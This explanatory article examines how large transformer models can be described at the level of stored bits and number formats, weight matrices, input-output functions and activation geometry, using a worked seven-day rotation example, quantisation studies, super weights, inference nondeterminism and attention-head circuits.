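# Levels of Description for Large Neural Models: Bits, Weights, Functions and the Geometry of Activations

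## What a level of description is

A level of description is a choice of which facts about a system to keep, and which to ignore, when explaining what the system does. An engineer can describe a gas by the position and speed of every molecule, or by its temperature and pressure, and both descriptions are true. Similarly, a large neural model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can be described as a file of stored bits, a set of matrices, a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, or an arrangement of points, regions and paths in the spaces that its intermediate results occupy. Researchers work at all of these levels and disagree about what each one explains.

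### How a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) for each token. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A large model has dozens of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part.

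Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the layer multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key (multiply matching entries, then add up the products) gives a score. The layer turns a position's scores for itself and all earlier positions into positive shares that sum to one. It then averages the value vectors according to these shares, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream. In "The keys to the cabinet", a high score for "keys" can bring the information that the subject is plural to "cabinet", where the model must predict the verb. Each layer runs many of these units, called heads, in parallel.

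The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works at each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts every entry of the product through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. Writing x for the residual stream and leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

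After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score sᵢ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

This account involves two kinds of number. The entries of the matrices are weights, or parameters, which are set by training and stay the same for every input. The queries, the shares and the residual stream are activations, which the model computes for each input. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the basic arrangement of units, weighted links and a learning procedure that adjusts the weights has not changed since the first neural networks. The changes have mostly been in scale, training and the wiring between units.

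### What a level ignores

A level of description can be identified by the differences it leaves out. Two files that store the same weights in a different order contain different bits but the same matrices. Two networks with different matrices may compute the same function. Two functions that differ only on inputs nobody supplies produce the same observed behaviour. The levels do not quite form a strict hierarchy, though, because two models with identical outputs can arrange their activations differently, and many sets of weights are compatible with one arrangement.

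Which level of description is useful also depends on what the person asking needs to know. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, observes that the same event in a computer has a physical explanation (the magnetisation of hardware registers), a mathematical one (binary strings) and a rational one (the string stands for a goal). He considers all three legitimate. In his example of a system that rates the risk of bank loans, a teller needs to know which personal data go in and which output matters, while the engineer who maintains the system needs to know its parameters or internal representations. Zednik also warns that knowing the parameters is not enough to fully understand a deep network, because deep networks learn representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual weights.

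He seems right about usefulness. But a description can satisfy both the person who gives it and the engineer and still be false of the system, so we need something other than the asker's satisfaction to determine whether it is true.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, set out the best-known scheme of levels in a 1982 book. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what counts as solving it. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. The standard example is a cash register, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) work through. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. Its algorithm may add decimal numerals from the lowest digit, carrying when a sum exceeds nine, or it may use binary or Roman numerals.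 The algorithm can be implemented in gears or silicon.

Researchers can use Marr's top level to predict how a language model will behave before they look inside it. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, expect it to perform better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where commonness should be irrelevant. In their example, GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list and was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. The training objective gives a reason for this gap that would be hard to find in a list of weights.

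The scheme is harder to apply at its lower levels. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. He et al. class it as algorithmic, because it separates out what the model represents. Ku et al. class it as implementation, along with the study of activation geometry. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a 2025 paper that compares prompting with the study of model internals, also puts the latter at the implementation level, while describing the abstractions it uses as geometric.

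Part of the reason is that Marr's levels depend on what one counts as the system. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, show this with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. If the system is the whole game-player, its learning rule is the algorithm and its image-processing network is implementation. If the system is only the image-processing network, that network is the algorithm, and implementation means the choice between one graphics processor and several. Hamrick and Mohamed analyse how a network learns. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, add that if one applies Marr's middle level to the trained network without interpreting its contents, the result is trivial, because the representations are the activation vectors and the algorithm is the sequence of multiplications. That description fits every transformer,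 so it explains nothing about a particular one.

Bits, matrices, functions and geometry do not fit neatly into Marr's three levels. Bits belong to implementation on most readings. Matrices are implementation to someone studying grammar in a language model, but algorithm to someone programming a graphics processor. The function a model computes looks computational because it pairs inputs with outputs, but Marr's top level concerns the problem to be solved, and the function GPT-4 computes includes its failure at 29. Authors differ on whether geometry belongs to algorithm or implementation, and Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the two.

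One response is to add levels. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, splits implementation into a system's intrinsic causal structure, its functions as an organism and its coupling to an environment. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a more modest approach, using the word "interpretation" to mark dependence on a chosen level of computational abstraction. For trained networks, the second approach of naming the level each time and stating what it leaves out is probably more useful.

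### Smolensky's level between symbols and neurons

In the 1980s, researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks called their approach connectionism. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) argued that these networks have their own level of description. It rejected the view of some critics that the networks were poor models of the brain, and the view of others that they were an unusual kind of hardware for running ordinary symbolic programs.

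His argument starts from the mathematics, in which a network's state at any moment is a vector with one number per unit, and an equation with the weights as its constants governs how the vector changes. If each unit stood for one concept, he argues, the simple arithmetic between units would be too weak for hard tasks such as answering questions. A concept must therefore be a pattern over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. In one model of English past tenses, the verb "go" was a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The equation is exact for units, but an analyst has to derive any law between concepts from it, and will usually get only an approximation.

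Smolensky concluded that a description in terms of concepts and rules will be incomplete, informal or imprecise, and that only the vector equations can be complete and exact. He compared the two to classical and quantum mechanics. Symbols describe the large-scale structure approximately, and a good theory of the vectors should explain where that approximation holds. The vector level also lies above the level of brain cells, since its equations omit the cells' positions in space, their many types of signal and their discrete pulses.

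Smolensky offered this as a set of hypotheses about human cognition and left the defence of them to other work. Half of the claim is clearly true of a transformer, because the vector equations are the program. They hold exactly apart from rounding, although they advance in discrete steps, whereas Smolensky's ran in continuous time. The open half is whether a symbolic description of the same model could also be exact. It can be for networks built for the purpose. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky and Fernandez (2024) wrote symbolic programs in their own language and compiled them into transformers that execute them exactly. This shows that the architecture permits an exact symbolic description, but not that trained transformers have one.

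Evidence about trained networks comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a study that Smolensky co-wrote. If a model encoded "cats chase dogs" by adding a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same encoding. The study tests a richer scheme, in which each word (a filler, f) combines with its position in the structure (a role, r):

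E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is the table of all products of an entry of fᵢ with an entry of rᵢ, and W and b stretch, turn and shift the sum into the model's own space. McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the encodings of small networks and of seven language models. When they replaced the real encodings with the equation's output, the models' behaviour changed little or not at all. This result roughly fits the 1988 picture, in which symbols are a good approximation to something continuous. It also places symbols further inside the model than the account of Griffiths and colleagues, who use symbols to characterise the problem at Marr's computational level and leave the algorithmic level to subsymbolic processes.

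### Seven days on a circle

A model small enough to check by hand makes these differences concrete. It answers one question: which day comes two days after a given day? Number the days from Monday, k = 0, to Sunday, k = 6, and give each day a point in the plane:

h_k = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

The seven points lie on a circle of radius one, 51.4° apart. The model multiplies the point for the input day by a 2×2 matrix that rotates it by 102.9°, or two steps (the semicolon separates the rows):

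R = [−0.2225, −0.9749; 0.9749, −0.2225]

It then scores each day by the dot product of that day's point with the rotated point, and picks the day with the highest score. With Friday as input, R maps (−0.9010, −0.4339) to (0.6235, −0.7818), which is Sunday's point.

| Day | k | h_k | Score when the input is Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1.0000, 0.0000) | 0.6235 |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.6235, 0.7818) | −0.2225 |
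| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.2225, 0.9749) | −0.9010 |
| Thursday | 3 | (−0.9010, 0.4339) | −0.9010 |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.9010, −0.4339) | −0.2225 |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.2225, −0.9749) | 0.6235 |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.6235, −0.7818) | 1.0000 |

The model keeps a transformer's lookup of vectors at the start and its scoring at the end, with one matrix between them in place of attention and MLP layers. Real language models also form circular patterns for cyclical data, so the circle is a realistic choice.

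At the level of bits, the model is a 576-bit string that encodes 18 numbers at 32 bits each (14 for the points and four for the matrix). The string includes everything in the file, but it doesn't specify the number format or the order of operations, without which it could equally be part of a photograph.

The matrix description keeps the four entries of R and ignores how the computer stores them, which is harmless until the matrix is applied many times. The entries above have only four decimals, so each rotation falls short by about 0.0008°. After some 31,600 applications, the error exceeds half a step and the model outputs the wrong day. R alone also doesn't show that only seven points in the plane matter.

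Described as a function, the model maps any point x to the seven scores h_j · Rx. This description omits the steps used to compute the scores. A model that rotates by 51.4° twice, with two matrices and twice as many weights between lookup and scoring, computes the same function.

In the circle description, the model represents each day as an angle and moves it forward by two steps. This description leaves out the choice of axes, because one could rotate or flip the whole circle and adjust the matrix to match. It also leaves out distance from the centre, because a point at Friday's angle but three times as far out still gives Sunday.

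Described by its behaviour, the model is the rule "k becomes k + 2, less 7 if the result exceeds 6". This description leaves out the model's internals, so it applies equally to a list of seven question-and-answer pairs, which behaves identically but contains no circle.

### Four tests for a level

Each of these descriptions is true of the model, so we need other criteria to rank them. The first is how short the description is. The rule for behaviour takes one line, while the bits take 576 places. The length should include every number that the analyst had to fit, which makes some elegant explanations long. For example, the equation of McCoy and colleagues fits on one line, but it needs a fitted vector for every filler and every role, plus W and b.

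Accuracy is a competing requirement. A description should predict what the model does, including its errors, and should be judged by whether it reproduces the model's output as well as by how closely its numbers match. This is why McCoy and colleagues, after showing that their equation produced similar vectors, passed those vectors to the rest of the original network and checked the answers. In the seven-day model, the bits predict every output, including the failure after 31,600 rotations, which the ideal circle does not predict.

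A third test is whether we can change a part that the description names, make the corresponding change in the model, and get the predicted result. Causal abstraction turns this into a formal relation between a simple model and a detailed one. The circle does well on this test. Making the model add three days requires a turn of 154.3°, which means new entries of −0.9010 and ±0.4339. The list of seven pairs predicts every answer of the original model but doesn't show which weights to alter. In work on language models, McCoy and colleagues edited the encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" moved from the subject's adjective to the object's. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

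Finally, a description should hold on inputs that were not used to find it. If a point halfway between Friday and Saturday is put into the seven-day model, the circle predicts a tie between Sunday and Monday, and the scores for those days are tied. The list has no entry for such a point. McCoy and colleagues ran a comparable check by fitting their equation to sentences in which "scientist" appeared but never as the subject. The fitted equation also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject. They take this as evidence against a rival account, in which a model stores a separate code for every pairing of word and position. If that account were right, an analyst could not work out the code for a pairing absent from the fitted sentences.

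## Bits and number formats

Almost all of a large model's file consists of weights stored in binary. Reading them requires knowing the number format, which specifies how many bits make up each number and what each bit contributes to its value.

### How a computer stores a weight

Most formats are a binary version of scientific notation. In float32, the format of the seven-day model, one bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, and 23 give the fraction, or mantissa, which holds the significant digits:

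value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

The upper-right entry of the seven-day matrix is −0.9749, which equals −1.9498 × 2⁻¹. Its 32 bits are:

1 01111110 11110011001001100001100

The first bit makes the number negative, the next eight encode 126, and the last 23 encode 0.9498.

More exponent bits allow a wider range of sizes, and more fraction bits allow finer distinctions. Many language models use bfloat16 (BF16), which keeps the eight exponent bits of float32 but has only seven for the fraction. The table shows the effect of rounding each entry of the seven-day matrix to the nearest number in a smaller format.

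| Format | Sign, exponent, fraction bits | −0.9749 becomes | −0.2225 becomes | Rotation falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1, 8, 23 | −0.9749 | −0.2225 | 0.0008° |
| float16 | 1, 5, 10 | −0.9751 | −0.2225 | 0.0014° |
| bfloat16 | 1, 8, 7 | −0.9766 | −0.2227 | 0.013° |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | −1 | −0.2188 | 0.5° |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 | 12.9° |

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Most weights in a real model are much smaller than 0.5, so nearly all of them would round to zero. Practical 4-bit formats therefore store a scale for each small block of weights. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses an 8-bit scale for each block of 16 weights and applies a float32 scale on top of that. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) compares NVFP4 with rival formats.

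Integer formats use evenly spaced values instead. For b bits, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the step between neighbouring values as

s = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

Each group of 128 weights has its own step size. At four bits, the file stores a whole number from 0 to 15 for each weight, plus the values needed to convert each group back.

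A complete bit-level description would start with the weights. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) puts the 70 billion parameters of Llama-3.1-70B at 140 gigabytes in BF16, which is about 1.1 trillion bits. The description would also need the shape and order of every matrix, the number format and its scales, the token vocabulary and the program. It would need the order in which the processor adds numbers too, because rounding makes a sum depend on that order.

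### Drexler's argument about code

In *LLMs and Beyond* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that a language model can't be explained by its program, as most software can: "The magic is in the numbers, not the machinery." He points out that a transformer's instructions do not depend on what the input means. The program performs the same multiplications and additions for a sonnet as for a tax return. A working GPT also fits into about 300 lines of code, which is too little to contain the model's knowledge.

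Running the same 300 lines of code with random numbers in place of the trained weights produces gibberish, which supports his view. The code is identical in both cases, so it can't account for the difference. This matches Davies and Khakzar's point about the sequence of multiplications. A description that fits every transformer can't explain why one model correctly names the capital of Peru and another doesn't.

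"The numbers" could mean the weights or the activations. Drexler locates meaning in the geometry of activations, partly because of a calculation of how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into 4,096 dimensions, and he calls the parameters "each meaningless in itself". The argument about code does not establish that meaning lies in the activations rather than the weights. Its premise that the instructions are the same for every input is equally true of the weights. That might seem to favour the activations, since they do change with the input. But the comparison with random numbers favours the weights, because they are what differs between the trained model and the random one.

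Drexler's argument supports describing a model as numbers rather than code, but we need other evidence to choose between weights and geometry. The remark about meaningless parameters doesn't favor geometry, since a single activation can be just as uninformative. In the seven-day model, for example, a first coordinate of −0.9010 belongs to both Thursday and Friday.

### Rounding and bit flips in the seven-day model

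Whether we can describe a model by its numbers and forget the bits depends on how its answers respond when the bits change. Rounding the seven-day matrix to one decimal gives

R ≈ [−0.2, −1.0; 1.0, −0.2]

This matrix rotates by 101.3° instead of 102.9°. It also stretches every point by 2%, which does not affect the answers. The angle error is about 1.5°, and an answer changes only if the error exceeds half a step, or 25.7°, so no answer changes. Storing the matrix as 4-bit integers gives exactly the same angle, and even the 12.9° error of the unscaled FP4 format is too small to change an answer.

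If the model applies the rounded matrix repeatedly without picking a day between steps, the first wrong answer comes at the 17th application. With four decimals, it comes after about 31,600. If the model picks a day after each step and restarts from that day's exact point, the error never builds up. Similarly, a small error in a transformer affects later text only if it changes which token the program picks.

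Suppose we flip the sign bit of the upper-right entry, so that −0.9749 becomes +0.9749. Monday (day 0) still gives Wednesday, because its point is (1, 0) and the model multiplies the altered entry by zero. Tuesday (day 1) lands on (0.6235, 0.4339), at an angle of 34.8°. The nearest day is Tuesday itself, so the model answers Tuesday instead of Thursday (day 3). The model also gets the other five days wrong.

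Flipping the last fraction bit of the same entry changes it by about 0.00000006 and alters no answer. Each edit changes one of 576 bits, and we have to read the bits as numbers in a matrix to see why one edit is harmless and the other is not. This is a good reason to describe the numbers rather than the bits, at least for this model.

### What quantisation costs large models

Engineers often round trained weights to a smaller format to save memory and time, which is called quantisation. Rounding the weights of Llama-3.1-70B from 16 bits to 4 bits reduces their total size from 140 to 35 gigabytes, so they fit on one processor instead of two. Testing rounded models also shows how much the removed bits affect performance.

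Eight-bit formats reduce accuracy only slightly. Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* reports that, in these tests, 8-bit floating point reduced accuracy by less than the measurement noise, and 8-bit integers reduced it by 1–3%. Models with 4-bit integer weights rivalled the 8-bit versions in many settings.

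Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, also degrade quickly below four bits. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 48.7% over five benchmarks in BF16 and 47.4% with 4-bit weights, but only 38.1% with 3-bit weights, even with the better of two rounding methods. In a study of tool use in Polish, *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), three models became unusable below three bits, although each failed differently.

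The accuracy lost to quantisation depends on the task as well as the bit width. In Liu and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by up to four times as much on AIME, an American mathematics competition, as on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports an average loss of 7.16% on GSM8K, while on AIME the quantised models often failed completely. That paper's AIME result needs some care, because even the full-precision models could not solve all of the problems, and small models lost the most accuracy.

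How much quantization reduces a model's accuracy depends on the length of the input and the method of rounding, as well as the number of bits. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) compares a 4-bit format called BNB-nf4 with 8-bit floating point. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, there was no significant difference. At 128,000 tokens, the odds of a right answer with BNB-nf4 were about 0.4 times those with the 8-bit format. Another 4-bit method, AWQ, showed no significant loss against the 8-bit format even at that length.

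The final score can hide the effects of quantisation on agents, meaning models that call tools in a loop until they finish a task. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found no significant drop in score when agents moved from BF16 to 4-bit integers. In one set of telecom tasks, however, an agent that already tended to invent tools that were not on its list called them about 2.5 times as often after quantisation. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, so the agents could recover. Only 0.18% of the 4-bit agent's invented calls named a tool that the original had never invented. Rounding made existing faults more frequent and added almost no new ones, roughly as one would expect from a small disturbance to the same matrices.

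*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that 4-bit coding agents can keep their accuracy on programming problems while taking different steps, using tools differently and failing in different ways.

Small comparisons of this kind warrant some caution because the result can depend on how the models are scored. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) tested how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recover when a tool temporarily fails. With one prompt for a Llama model, the 4-bit version scored 17.5 points higher when each version was scored only on the tasks it could complete without faults. The difference disappeared when both were scored on the same tasks, and the 8-bit version led by 28.3 points when the whole process was scored.

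We can usually discard 12 of every 16 bits in a model's weights, if we choose the rounding well, and the model will answer most questions as before. Whatever explains those answers must therefore be present in coarse versions of the weight matrices. However, rounding can change the exact steps of a particular run even when it doesn't change the accuracy.

### One weight among billions

A small average error in the matrices can still badly damage a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and the model wrote gibberish. When they left that weight alone and zeroed the 7,000 largest others, accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

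This "super weight" is in the second matrix of an early MLP layer. It multiplies an activation that is already large, which puts an enormous number into one entry of the residual stream. Later layers add to the stream without erasing that number, so it persists through the rest of the model. One effect is to reduce the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model's top choice was "cold", with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous activation on its own recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act in other ways.

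Outliers like these also make rounding less accurate. Suppose a group of 128 weights lies between −0.05 and 0.05. At four bits, the step between adjacent rounded values is about 0.007. If one weight in the group is 1.0 instead, the step grows to 0.07, and the other 127 weights all round to one of two values. Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by limiting the outliers before rounding and then putting the super weight back at its original precision.

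Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. They then zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models and found no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon is not universal. But Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, and the super weight in Llama-7B was not the largest weight, so the second test may have missed any super weights in those models.

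In the same study, training only the largest weights of two models reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In the smaller model, training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, though in a single run. A weight can thus be essential to a model without being useful to train. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a parallel at a larger scale. In models that send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called "experts", a very small number of the experts are critical.

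Super weights are consistent with the matrix description, since they are matrix entries and one can predict the collapse from the exact matrices. It is a mistake, however, to treat two matrices as equivalent because their entries are close on average. Super weights also complicate Drexler's remark that each parameter is meaningless in itself, although affecting nearly every sentence makes a number important more than it gives the number a meaning of its own.

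### Computing with rounding error

The matrix description can also fail when every entry is exactly right. Multiplying a vector by several matrices in a row has the same effect as multiplying it by their product, a single matrix. Neural networks put nonlinear functions between their matrices because extra layers would otherwise add nothing to what the network can compute.

That reasoning assumes exact arithmetic. The smallest ordinary positive number in float32 is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Some software replaces anything closer to zero with zero, which makes even addition nonlinear near zero. If m is this smallest number, the exact sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. If the computer adds the first two numbers first, it gets 0.9m, replaces it with zero, and ends with m. If it adds the last two first, it gets −0.6m, replaces that with zero, and ends with 2.5m.

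OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes an experiment that uses the nonlinearity of rounding to zero. The network had three layers of matrices, with constants added but no nonlinear functions, and its task was to recognise handwritten digits. With ordinary training, it reached 92% accuracy on new images. Ordinary training uses derivatives computed as if the arithmetic were exact, so they don't reflect the effect of rounding to zero. The researchers therefore used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score better, and scaled the activations down to around 10⁻³⁸. The network then reached 96.7% on new images and over 99% on the training images.

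An analyst who multiplied out these matrices would get a linear function, which is not what the network computes. Explaining this network also requires the bits and the rules of the processor. However, the experiment depended on pushing activations towards the bottom of the float32 range, so we can infer little from it about models whose activations are of ordinary size. For those models, the matrix description is enough as long as the numbers stay well away from the limits of the format.

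### Identical prompts, different answers

A more common failure in ordinary use is that the same prompt can produce different text at temperature zero. The program always picks the token with the highest probability at that setting, so the text should never vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers when sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

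The differences begin with rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets zero, because the format has too few digits to store the sum exactly. If it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and the results were identical to the last bit. This counts against a common theory that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, so that each run adds the numbers differently.

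The lab traced the cause to changes in batch size. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and it splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. A stranger's request can therefore change the last bits of someone else's scores. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, those bits determine which one the model picks. The lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

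The matrix description assigns each prompt a single set of scores and doesn't account for other users, so it fails when the top scores are nearly tied. Once "Queens" or "New York City" is in the text, it becomes part of the model's input, and the matrices again predict the next scores closely. But an early difference can change everything that follows, especially in a long piece of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses, and that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead reasoning models to different chains of thought and affect their accuracy.

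Rounding differences in the last bits can disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers with the current weights, and another computes the updates to them. Both use the same matrices, but they round differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model this way on mathematics problems without correcting for the mismatch, its reward collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly with the correction, and also without it once the two programs produced bitwise identical results.

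## Matrices and the freedom to change coordinates

Rounding aside, a trained model is a list of matrices, and anyone with the file can multiply, compare and decompose them without giving the model any text. But many different lists of matrices compute the same function, so an analyst has to work out which properties of a matrix affect the model's behaviour and which depend only on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

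### Two products for each attention head

Call an attention head's query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, and its fourth matrix W_O. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the four matrices act only in pairs. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i, and let ᵀ mean swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Leaving out a constant, the score that position i gives to position j is

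(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

If Aᵢⱼ is the share that results from this score, the head adds the following vector to the stream at position i:

W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_V xⱼ) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The query–key product, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines which positions an attention head takes information from. The value–output product, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies from those positions and how it changes the residual stream. Queries, keys and values are only intermediate results, so two heads with the same two products behave identically.

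Suppose the stream has 4,096 entries and the head's queries have 128. Each product then has 16.8 million entries, although the two matrices that form it have only about a million in total. Any input to the product is first reduced to 128 numbers, so the product responds to at most 128 independent directions in the stream, a number called its rank, and ignores at least 3,968 others. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common sizes for a head, and note that two heads can therefore easily use separate parts of the stream without affecting each other.

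In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, an analyst can express both products in terms of tokens. Let W_E be the matrix of starting vectors for the tokens and W_U the final matrix that scores them. Then W_U W_O W_V W_E is a table with one row and one column per token, and each entry is how much attending to one token raises the score of another. A similar table, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, gives the attention scores between tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

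Elhage and colleagues searched these tables for large entries and found three-token patterns such as "keep … in mind", in which a head at "in" attends to the earlier "keep" and raises the score of "mind". They also found mistakes the model makes. If one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because which next tokens it raises depends only on "keep". Someone testing the model only through its inputs and outputs would have had to think of trying those phrases.

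A table can also be summarised by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the value–output table, a positive eigenvalue indicates a combination of tokens that raises its own scores, which suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied. The measure is imperfect, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database, where the procedure is clear but nobody can keep all the entries in mind.

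### The singular value decomposition

The standard way to summarise a large matrix is the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of the input with a direction v, multiplies it by a number σ, and outputs the direction u scaled by the result. The v directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u directions. The numbers σ are the singular values, which are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero, so a head with 128-entry queries needs at most 128 pieces for each product. Keeping only the first k pieces gives the closest possible matrix of rank k, measured by the sum of the squared errors in the entries.

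The seven-day matrix R is a rotation, so it doesn't change lengths and both of its singular values are 1. Any two perpendicular input directions can therefore serve as v₁ and v₂. The decomposition shows that no direction in the plane is special, but the singular values alone don't show that the model adds two days.

### Stretching the seven-day model

Now double the first coordinate of every day in the seven-day model. Monday moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0), and the circle becomes an ellipse. To keep the answers right, the matrix has to change as well:

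R′ = [−0.2225, −1.9499; 0.4875, −0.2225]

The scoring step also needs its own list of points, with every first coordinate halved instead of doubled. The halving cancels the doubling, so the stretched model gives the same seven scores as before for every input day, although it needs 14 extra numbers for the second list.

One of the four weights has doubled and another has halved. Some distances have changed too. On the circle, neighbouring days are all 0.87 apart. On the ellipse, Thursday and Friday are still 0.87 apart, but Tuesday and Wednesday are 1.70 apart. An analyst who measured distances in the stretched model might conclude that it treats Thursday and Friday as more alike than Tuesday and Wednesday, but nothing in the model's behaviour would support that conclusion.

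Even the singular values change, from 1 and 1 to 1.97 and 0.51, but the eigenvalues stay the same. Their sum equals the sum of the two diagonal entries, −0.445, which is twice the cosine of 102.9°, so we can still recover the angle of rotation. Raw weights and distances are therefore unreliable evidence about what a model computes, unless we know which changes of coordinates leave its output unchanged.

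### Which changes a real transformer permits

A transformer allows fewer changes of coordinates than the seven-day model. The table shows how much freedom each part allows, for a stream with 4,096 entries and heads with 128 entries each.

| Part of the model | Changes that leave the output the same | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation or reflection, the same in all layers | 8,386,560 |
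| Residual stream with LayerNorm | The same, if the all-ones direction stays fixed | 8,382,465 |
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix | 16,384 per head |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | Rotation and scaling within each of 64 planes | 128 per head |
| Values and outputs | Any invertible matrix | 16,384 per head |
| MLP neurons | Reordering and, in many designs, rescaling | At most one per neuron |

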